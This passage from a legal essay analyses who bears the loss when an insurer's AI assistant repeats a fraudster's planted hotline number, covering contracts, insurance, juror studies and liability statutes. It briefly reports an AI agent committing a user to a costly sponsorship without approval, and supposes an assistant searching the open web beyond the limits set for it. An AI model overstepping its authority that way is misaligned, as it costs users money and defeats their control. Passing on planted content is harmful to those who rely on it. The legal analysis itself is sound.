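If the vendor charges $12,000 a year and the supply agreement caps its liability at one year's fees, the insurer can recover only $12,000 of the vendor's $27,143 share and bears $83,000 itself. The policyholder could still sue the vendor directly, and the cap would not limit that claim.

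Caps of this kind are normal. Common Paper, a company that provides standard contracts, found that 99% of subscription software agreements set the cap as a multiple of the fees paid, and 96% set it equal to those fees. Caps at half the fees fell from 7% of agreements in 2024 to 2.5% in 2026, so customers may have gained a little bargaining power.

The best survey of AI vendors' contracts comes from Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, who used data from the contract-rating company TermScout:

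| Term | AI vendors | Subscription software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not state how many AI contracts were in the sample, so the figures are only a rough guide. The clearest difference is in *warranties*, which are promises that a product meets a certain standard. A warranty that the assistant matches its documentation would help the insurer only if the documentation covered the problem, for example by stating that the assistant takes telephone numbers only from an approved list. Even then, the cap would limit how much the insurer could recover unless the contract made an exception.

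An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Only 33% of the AI vendors in Mack's data indemnify customers against claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property, and that indemnity would not cover the hotline claim. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that OpenAI's indemnity for business customers does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A customer that skipped verification might therefore lose this protection.

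Some indemnities protect the vendor instead. The same study quotes terms from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, that require users to cover claims relating to their inputs and outputs. If the insurer had agreed to a similar term and the policyholder recovered $95,000 from the vendor, the vendor could try to claim the full amount from the insurer.

Under AI providers' terms, ordinary users can recover little. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined six generative AI services from the position of a European consumer. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality or suitability, even to paying users. The paper also quotes an Anthropic term that limits the company's total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Consumer law may override some of these terms.

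Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that sophisticated buyers now push for defined services and performance warranties, especially for AI agents that act with little human involvement. An English court can strike down an unreasonable liability cap in a vendor's standard terms, but a large insurer with its own lawyers would struggle to show that a common term was unreasonable.

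### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurance companies buy liability insurance too, so the insurer may hope its own *carrier*, the company that insures it, will pay the $83,000. Two kinds of policy could apply. A *general liability* policy covers bodily injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation. An *errors and omissions* policy covers financial losses that customers suffer because of mistakes in a business's services, so it fits the hotline better.

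Since January 2026, American carriers have been able to add standard AI exclusions to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts forms that many carriers use, wrote the exclusions. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the broadest exclusion also removes cover for defamation and similar claims.

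These forms could leave a business without cover if its assistant gave a sick traveller a false emergency number. They make little difference to the hotline claim, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss.

An exclusion from the carrier Berkley threatens the insurer more. Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026). It excludes claims based on the use of AI "by any person or entity", including claims that a business had inadequate AI policies or training (quoted in Robinson, *The AI Liability Squeeze*, 2026). The policyholder's complaint that the insurer should have checked the assistant's answers would almost certainly fall within this exclusion.

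The clause also excludes claims that a business failed to detect content that someone else created with AI. An insurer that used no AI might therefore lose its cover if an employee read out a number from a web page that the fraudster wrote with a chatbot.

It is hard to tell how common these exclusions are. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, but that figure does not show what share of businesses they affect. A month later, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found a divided market with no clear standard. By November, the exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

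A policy that doesn't mention AI may be better for the insurer than one that does, because carelessly failing to check an AI system's answer is still a careless mistake. A broad AI exclusion invites disputes over what caused a loss. If an employee misreads a correct number from a script that an AI system drafted, the insurer might argue that the loss arose out of AI, while the business might argue that it arose out of the employee's mistake. American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over this wording, and Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports a similar warning from the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker.

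Businesses can buy separate AI insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and from the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London.

The insurer's recovery also depends on the vendor's insurance. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* raises the question of what a vendor's indemnity is worth without adequate insurance behind it. If the vendor is a small company with no insurance and little cash, the insurer may not recover even the $12,000, and would then bear the whole $95,000.

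### An experiment with mock jurors

The percentages in the hotline example are invented. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people divide fault when AI is involved. They recruited 199 American adults online as mock jurors and gave each two of four short cases.

One case closely resembles the hotline. A fan of a TikTok influencer made fake recordings of her crying that she had been kidnapped. He used a general-purpose AI system for one recording and ordinary voice-cloning software for the others, then shared them all on a fan forum. A scammer played one of them to the influencer's husband, who sent $100,000 without calling her to check. The police never found the scammer and could not tell which recording the scammer had used. The couple sued the fan and the AI company.

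The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company behind the AI system, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault. Participants then divided the fault again between the other three.
3. The researchers explained how the law turns fault into money, and participants divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

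In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. Participants blamed it in 40% of answers about an AI system that leaked an author's manuscript, but in only 16% of answers about the voice-cloning scam.

The second phase shows who took on that blame. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Moving the AI system's whole share to the company would have raised the company's share to 55% and left the other two unchanged. Dividing it in proportion to the existing shares would have given the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The participant instead chose 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. For a victim who had lost $100,000, the increase from 10% to 25% would reduce the damages by $15,000.

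Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI system, the victim or the user received more blame than they would have if the company had taken on the AI system's whole share. Measured against a proportional division, leakage occurred in only 27%. The 73% figure assumes that a company should answer for everything people blame on its AI system. The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because it allows for the rise in everyone's percentage that must follow when one party drops out.

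In the third phase, learning the legal rules rarely changed the result. Some participants learned of a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability for a defendant at least 51% at fault. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the case. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they had a small one.

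Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for businesses and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm. Shifting blame from a wealthy company to a user who couldn't pay would then not reduce the victim's compensation. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but make exceptions for hazardous substances, and that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive also imposes joint and several liability. They accept that their rule would not help when blame shifts to the victim alone, and that it could burden small developers.

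The proposal might do little for the hotline victim, because it deals with careless parties and the missing 60% is a criminal's share. If a court made the insurer and the vendor jointly liable only for their combined share, the policyholder would still receive just $35,000. Section 14 deals directly with the criminal's share.

The study also treats the vendor and the institution as one party, "the deployer", because companies can divide the loss between themselves by contract. It therefore can't show how jurors would split fault between the insurer and its vendor. In the manuscript case, the "user" was an editor who gave an author's work to an AI system, so an institution may sometimes resemble the user more than the deployer. Participants also could not assign fault to the scammer.

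The participants, all of whom had university degrees, read a paragraph and decided alone, without hearing evidence or arguing with one another as real jurors do. No group repeated the first phase with the AI system still on the list, so some of the apparent leakage may be people giving slightly different answers the second time.

### Charging whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

Legal economists often ask which rule would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. In 1970 the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the least expense.

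In the hotline case, that is probably the insurer. In the earlier example, software that compares each answer with its directory costs $0.50 an answer. Policyholders could protect themselves by finding the number on their policy documents, but if that takes two minutes worth $1, it costs twice as much, and they would have to know about the danger. The vendor may not have the directory.

In the same example, the choice of rule affects whether the insurer has a financial reason to buy the software. Without the software, the expected loss was $2 an answer. Under several liability, the insurer would pay 25% of that, or $0.50, which is what the software costs. It would gain nothing by buying the software, and since many victims never sue, it would probably save money by not checking. Under joint and several liability with the cap, it would expect to pay 83% of each loss, so leaving the numbers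 unchecked would cost it up to $1.66 an answer.

The main objection to making the institution fully liable is that the vendor then has little reason to improve its product. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a professional, such as a surgeon, decides whether to follow an AI system's recommendation and whether to pay for a check that catches only some hallucinations. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, and customers can't see that amount.

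If the surgeon is liable for all the harm, the surgeon has the right incentive to check. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays none of the damages and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest. Suppose 20% of patients would suffer $100,000 of harm from an operation. In the model, a hallucinating system gives a random answer, so it wrongly recommends surgery for half of these patients. If the surgeon never checks, the developer's expected bill per patient is:

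20% × ½ × $100,000 × (share of answers that are hallucinations)

The developer's expected cost per patient is $10,000 multiplied by the hallucination rate, so reducing the rate by one percentage point saves $100. If the surgeon catches 80% of hallucinations, the same reduction saves only $20. Better human checking can therefore lead to a less accurate system, because the developer has less financial reason to improve it.

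The surgeon also has less reason to check when somebody else will pay. Concern for their reputation may make up for this, but it can also make them too cautious. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that liability should fall on the professional only when human checking is essential. As AI systems become accurate enough to use without checking, holding the developer liable becomes the better option.

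A possible compromise is to hold the professional liable unless they checked the output, in which case the developer is liable. In the hotline case, the insurer would pay if it had not compared the number with its directory, and the vendor would pay if the insurer had made the comparison but the error got through. Both would have a reason to take care. This rule depends on good records, because a court must be able to tell whether the professional checked.

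The model's result about investment assumes that customers can't judge accuracy. An insurer that can test assistants on its own questions can pay more for a better one, and a vendor that offers a meaningful warranty has a reason to live up to it. The model also leaves out the fraudster and assumes that whoever is liable will pay in full. In practice, capping the vendor's liability at one year's fees weakens its incentive to invest, whatever the court decides about fault.

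### Allocating fault from interaction logs

Rules that depend on what each party did need evidence of what each party did. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts divide fault using the *interaction log*, a timed record of the user's instructions, the system's outputs and actions, and any approvals. For the step that caused the harm, a court would ask:

1. Had a human given the system an overall goal?
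2. Does a recorded chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or legally binding, and did the system take it without asking for confirmation?

Yao applies these questions to the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao would find the developer or deployer at fault if the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend his money.

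If the log shows no chain connecting the harmful step to the user's goal, Yao would release the user and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. American product liability law would often bar that strict liability when the loss is purely financial. A court also cannot determine from the log how much care was reasonable or what percentage of the loss each party should bear. Legislation settles some of these questions instead. Colorado's new rule divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, and payment rules fix each bank's share of a fraud loss in advance.

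The company that controls the log may also have a stake in its contents. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or self-serving, which would give companies a reason to keep proper records.

In the hotline case, the log could show which web page the number came from and which settings the insurer had chosen. Suppose it shows that the insurer had limited the assistant to the insurer's own pages, but the assistant searched the open web anyway. A jury might swap the two companies' shares, assigning 25% to the vendor and 10% to the insurer. After contribution, the vendor would bear $67,857 and the insurer $27,143. But if the supply agreement still capped the vendor's share at $12,000, the insurer would bear $83,000, as before.

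## Legislation that changes the duty to check

Under the rules described so far, a court decides after the loss whether the insurer should have checked the hotline number. Legislators in California, Colorado, the EU and the UK have changed parts of that inquiry. Their laws range from a ban on one argument to a scheme that makes banks refund most fraud victims even when not at fault. None specifically covers an institution that passes on a fraudster's number, so we have to work out how each would apply to the hotline case.

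### California: the AI's autonomy is no defence

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from the bill AB 316, and Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the text. Air Canada and the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify made similar arguments about their chatbots and lost, even though no such statute applied.

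Defendants keep every other defence and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The insurer could still argue that the fraudster's crime broke the chain of causation, or that no reasonable insurer would have expected a planted number. According to the state senate's analysis, California Legislature's *AB 316*, late amendments clarified the bill's effect on other defences and evidence.

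The barred argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. An insurer is permitted to argue that the assistant's answer was unforeseeable, but its main evidence may be that the assistant acts autonomously. A court would presumably have to consider that evidence without treating autonomy as a complete defense.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It does not create a duty of care, so the policyholder would still have to establish one for a purely financial loss. It might even lead jurors to blame the victim more. In the mock-juror experiment, some participants who learned that an AI system cannot be at fault moved its share of the blame to the victim, and section 1714.46 leaves defendants free to encourage that.

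### Colorado: dividing fault for discrimination

Colorado's new law divides fault between vendors and institutions, but only in discrimination cases. The legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with this much narrower law weeks before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the new law drops the earlier Act's duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, and relies instead on notices and a few consumer rights.

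The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about people in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

Section 6-1-1707 applies when someone sues over such a decision under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The court must divide fault between developers and deployers. Suppose an employer's screening tool marks down older applicants, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the employer is 70% at fault and the developer 30%, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. The section does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows.

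The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. If the employer used an interview-scheduling tool to decide whom to reject, the developer would owe nothing. The section expressly allows claims against developers, so it seems claimants would not have to argue, as Derek Mobley has to against Workday, that the vendor was the employers' agent.

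The section voids any contract term that makes one of the two companies cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts, though both may still buy insurance. There is an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system for an unintended purpose.

The hotline claim falls outside section 6-1-1707 because it does not allege discrimination. The law also excludes chatbots that only answer customers' questions, if nobody intends them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. It gives victims no new right to sue.

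Its definition of "meaningful human review" could still influence how courts judge a check. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". An employee who approves a thousand answers an hour without opening the directory would fail that test. However, the law requires this review only when a person asks for it after a decision has gone against them, so a company can comply without checking anything beforehand. Even then, the review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

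### The EU AI Act: prescribing human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates checking before harm occurs, but mainly for *high-risk* systems. Some of these have sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, pricing life and health insurance and deciding who receives public benefits. The others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for sensitive uses to 2 December 2027 and the duties for products to 2 August 2028.

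Article 14 requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

Article 26 requires the institution to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a policyholder takes a year to find a lawyer, the institution may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

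These articles require the institution to have somebody capable of catching errors, but they do not generally require that person to verify each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some police and border uses are exempt. Rite Aid's employees, who confronted customers after an alert on a phone, would have fallen well short of this requirement.

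**Misuse by outsiders.** Article 14 aims to reduce risks from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use that departs from the system's intended purpose. This definition fits poorly when a fraudster plants a number on a web page, because the fraudster does not use the insurer's assistant at all and the policyholder uses it as intended.

Article 15 is more relevant because it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses, such as by poisoning training data or crafting deceptive inputs. But this duty falls on the vendor and concerns the system's design. Article 26 requires the institution to follow the vendor's instructions and monitor for risks, but it does not specifically require staff to look out for fraudsters.

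The hotline assistant is not a high-risk system, since it only tells customers how to report a claim. The Act's main rule for ordinary chatbots is that people should know they are dealing with AI. That rule would not have helped a policyholder who knew the assistant was a chatbot and trusted it because it belonged to the insurer.

### Whether a breach gives the victim a claim

The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages, so a victim who wants compensation needs a claim under another law. Anyone can complain to regulators, who can fine an institution that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

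Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who breaches a statute intended to protect others must compensate those it protects, and the compensation can include purely financial loss. German courts would have to decide whether Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act count as such statutes and whether they protect people's savings. An injured person may also be able to use a breach of Article 14 to have a court presume that a product was defective under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

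English and American courts also ask what a statute was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), rules meant to stop disease from spreading required a shipowner to carry animals in separate pens. He left out the pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claim failed because the rules were not meant to stop sheep from drowning. A victim of fraud could face the same objection if a court decided that human oversight requirements were meant to prevent discrimination and physical injury, not fraud.

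In England, breach of a statutory duty supports a claim for damages only if Parliament intended it to. Many American courts treat breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself (*negligence per se*) if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of accident that occurred. Elsewhere, the breach may only be evidence of carelessness. Even where the AI Act does not apply, a claimant could cite its Article 26 as evidence of what careful institutions do. That argument will be stronger once institutions have to comply with Article 26.

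### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. A court could have ordered the vendor or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If they refused, it would have presumed that they had breached the relevant duty of care. Under Article 4, the court would also have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if:

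1. The defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

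This would have helped the policyholder with the complaint that the insurer carelessly let the assistant take numbers from any web page, because that probably influenced the answer. It would not have helped with the complaint that the insurer failed to check the answer against its directory, because that failure came too late to influence the output (unless a court treated the missing filter as part of the system). The Directive was therefore poorly suited to claims that someone failed to verify an AI system's output.

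Recital 15 narrowed it further, stating that the Directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision when AI had only supplied information or advice. Tracing the harm to the person who made the decision would be no harder than in a case without AI. If a claims handler rejected a valid claim after reading an AI recommendation, the customer would have had to prove causation in the ordinary way.

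The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop its proposed AI Liability Directive. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason, "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* adds that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules. The European Parliament's internal market committee also considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*).

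Nannini, in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argues that the withdrawal complicates the law, because companies must now deal with 27 different national regimes. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out that the proposal left the meaning of fault, causation and damage to national law, so it would have harmonised little of substance. This weakens Nannini's argument, because companies would still have faced 27 definitions of fault under the directive, although claimants everywhere would have had similar tools for proving it.

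Courts may be able to recreate some of those tools. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses an EU ruling that national courts must not exclude circumstantial evidence or require medical research to prove causation, because that would undermine the effectiveness of an EU directive. It suggests that courts could apply similar reasoning to AI and arrive at presumptions like those in the withdrawn proposal. This reasoning is strongest for claims under the Product Liability Directive. An ordinary negligence claim usually rests on national law alone, so there may be no EU right for courts to make effective.

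### The UK's refunds for payment fraud

A victim who relies on any of these laws still has to prove a claim against someone. The UK has taken a different approach to *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, in which a fraudster tricks people into making a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, even if the firms did nothing wrong.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the main refund rules. The victim's bank normally pays the refund within five business days, and the firm that received the money covers half. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it after industry objections, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud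 claims under new regime*.

The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through the UK's two main bank transfer systems. They do not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about goods and services. The consumer group Which? notes that they also exclude transfers between accounts at the same bank.

Under the UK rules, a bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. In the earlier jury example, the policyholder lost 5% of the damages for ignoring the bank's warning. Under the UK rules, the same lapse would probably not reduce the refund at all, but a grossly negligent customer could lose all of it.

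Suppose a British policyholder loses £75,000 through the hotline by making an ordinary transfer to an account at another UK bank. They should recover at least £74,900 without having to prove anything about the assistant, and each bank would cover about half. If the fraudster's account were abroad, the policyholder would receive nothing under these rules. Nor would the rules have helped Fiona Philipp, the customer who sued Barclays, because her money went overseas.

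### Whether the refunds have worked

More victims now get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money in eligible claims during the first 18 months, or £316 million. But about 31% of the 438,300 claims were not eligible. Frontier Economics, which also counted claims outside the rules, found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The rate varied from 21% to 94% between firms, although part of that gap is due to how they recorded their data.

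Critics of compulsory refunds worry that customers will stop being careful. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence that customers are still careful, because the rate also depends on how strictly banks apply the exception. Frontier's finding that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy is a better reason to doubt that refunds have changed behaviour.

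It is harder to tell whether the rules have reduced fraud. Frontier found that the value of APP fraud through Faster Payments, the main transfer system, was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the rules' first year than in 2023. The evaluation had no comparison group because the rules applied to every firm at once. However, fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if the new costs had led them to act.

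Meanwhile, Seers reports in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that APP fraud losses grew by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. The figure comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which explains that it counts fraud when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier counted it when the payment took place. Frontier's method misses recent investment scams that victims have not yet noticed, and UK Finance's method includes older scams from before the rules took effect.

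That difference probably explains less of the latest increase. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by a further 22%, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026, when the rules had been in force for well over a year. These figures include international payments and larger companies, which the rules do not cover, so the increase may reflect fraudsters moving to less protected payments. Frontier heard evidence of this shift from people in the industry.

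Such a move could cancel most of the benefit. Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If unreported scams have fallen at the same rate as reported ones, the benefit rises by £18 million. If the rules also caused all the growth in international scams, it falls by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true effect is positive, partly because AI would probably have made fraud worse without the rules.

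### The EU's payment rules and online platforms

Under the UK scheme, the businesses where scams begin pay nothing. Business Quarter reports that 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and 16% through telecommunications networks, and that each channel accounted for a third of the losses. Setting a fair contribution for these businesses is difficult. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) describes a UK report that distinguished between carrying out a fraud and enabling one.

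Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will make a platform liable to a payment firm that has refunded a fraud victim if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This resembles the EU's hosting rule, which also depends on what the platform knew, and is much stricter than Section 230 in the United States.

EU payment firms will have to refund fewer kinds of fraud than British ones. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, victims will get a full refund when a fraudster impersonates their payment provider. Firms will also have to check that the payee's name matches the account, and cover fraud losses if that check fails.

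| Question | UK rules | Planned EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which victims get refunds? | Most victims of domestic APP fraud | Mainly victims of someone posing as their bank, or of a failed name check |
| Who pays? | The sending and receiving firms, half each | The payment firm, with a claim against some platforms |
| Does the hotline victim qualify? | Yes, if the payment is within the rules | Probably only if the name check failed |

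The hotline fraudster posed as an insurer, not a bank, so the impersonation rule would not apply. If no refund is due, the platform that ignored a warning about the planted number owes the bank nothing under this rule. The insurer would be hard to describe as a platform, because its assistant gives the insurer's own answers, not other people's posts.

*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The text still needed the European Parliament's approval and official publication. According to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), firms will have 21 months after the regulation enters into force to comply with most of it, and 27 months for the name checks and the related liability. The main rules are therefore unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

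### Refunds as a model for AI-enabled fraud

When AI-enabled fraud ends in a domestic bank transfer, the British rules already deal with it better than any of the AI statutes. The victim doesn't have to establish a duty of care, find an expert or explain how a model chose its answer. The rules apply equally whether the fraudster used a planted number, a cloned voice or an ordinary letter.

The weakness is that the insurer pays nothing, although it could have prevented the loss for $0.50 an answer. Once the banks have refunded the policyholder, the policyholder has little left to sue the insurer for. A bank might try to claim contribution from the insurer under the 1978 Act, but that would raise the same difficult questions about duty and causation.

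Parliament could also make the institution bear a fixed share of the loss. If the two banks and the insurer each paid a third of the £75,000, the insurer would owe £25,000 and have a reason to check the numbers its assistant gives out. But somebody would have to prove that the policyholder got the number from the assistant, which the banks don't currently need to know. Fixed shares work for banks because every transfer has a sending firm and a receiving firm, both regulated and recorded. An AI error may involve one company or several, and some of them may be abroad.

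The refund model also does little for people who are physically harmed. A refund returns a known sum of money, but a court has to assess how much harm a missed tumour did to a patient. Requiring institutions to carry insurance for such injuries might serve patients better.

### Reviews in England and the United States

The Law Commission is reviewing whether the product liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 suit digital products and AI. The review could settle whether software that a hospital uses through a web browser is a product, and whether a producer should be liable for defects that arise after supply. Parliament would have to legislate to implement the recommendations, and the policyholder would benefit only if it also extended the Act to purely financial loss, which even the EU's new Directive excludes.

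The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. It chose to write *Principles*, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures, because there were too few AI cases for a Restatement to summarise. Judges will be free to ignore them, although they often follow the Institute's work. The Institute emphasised physical harm when it announced the project, so the Principles may help the traveller who reached hospital too late more than the policyholder who lost $100,000.
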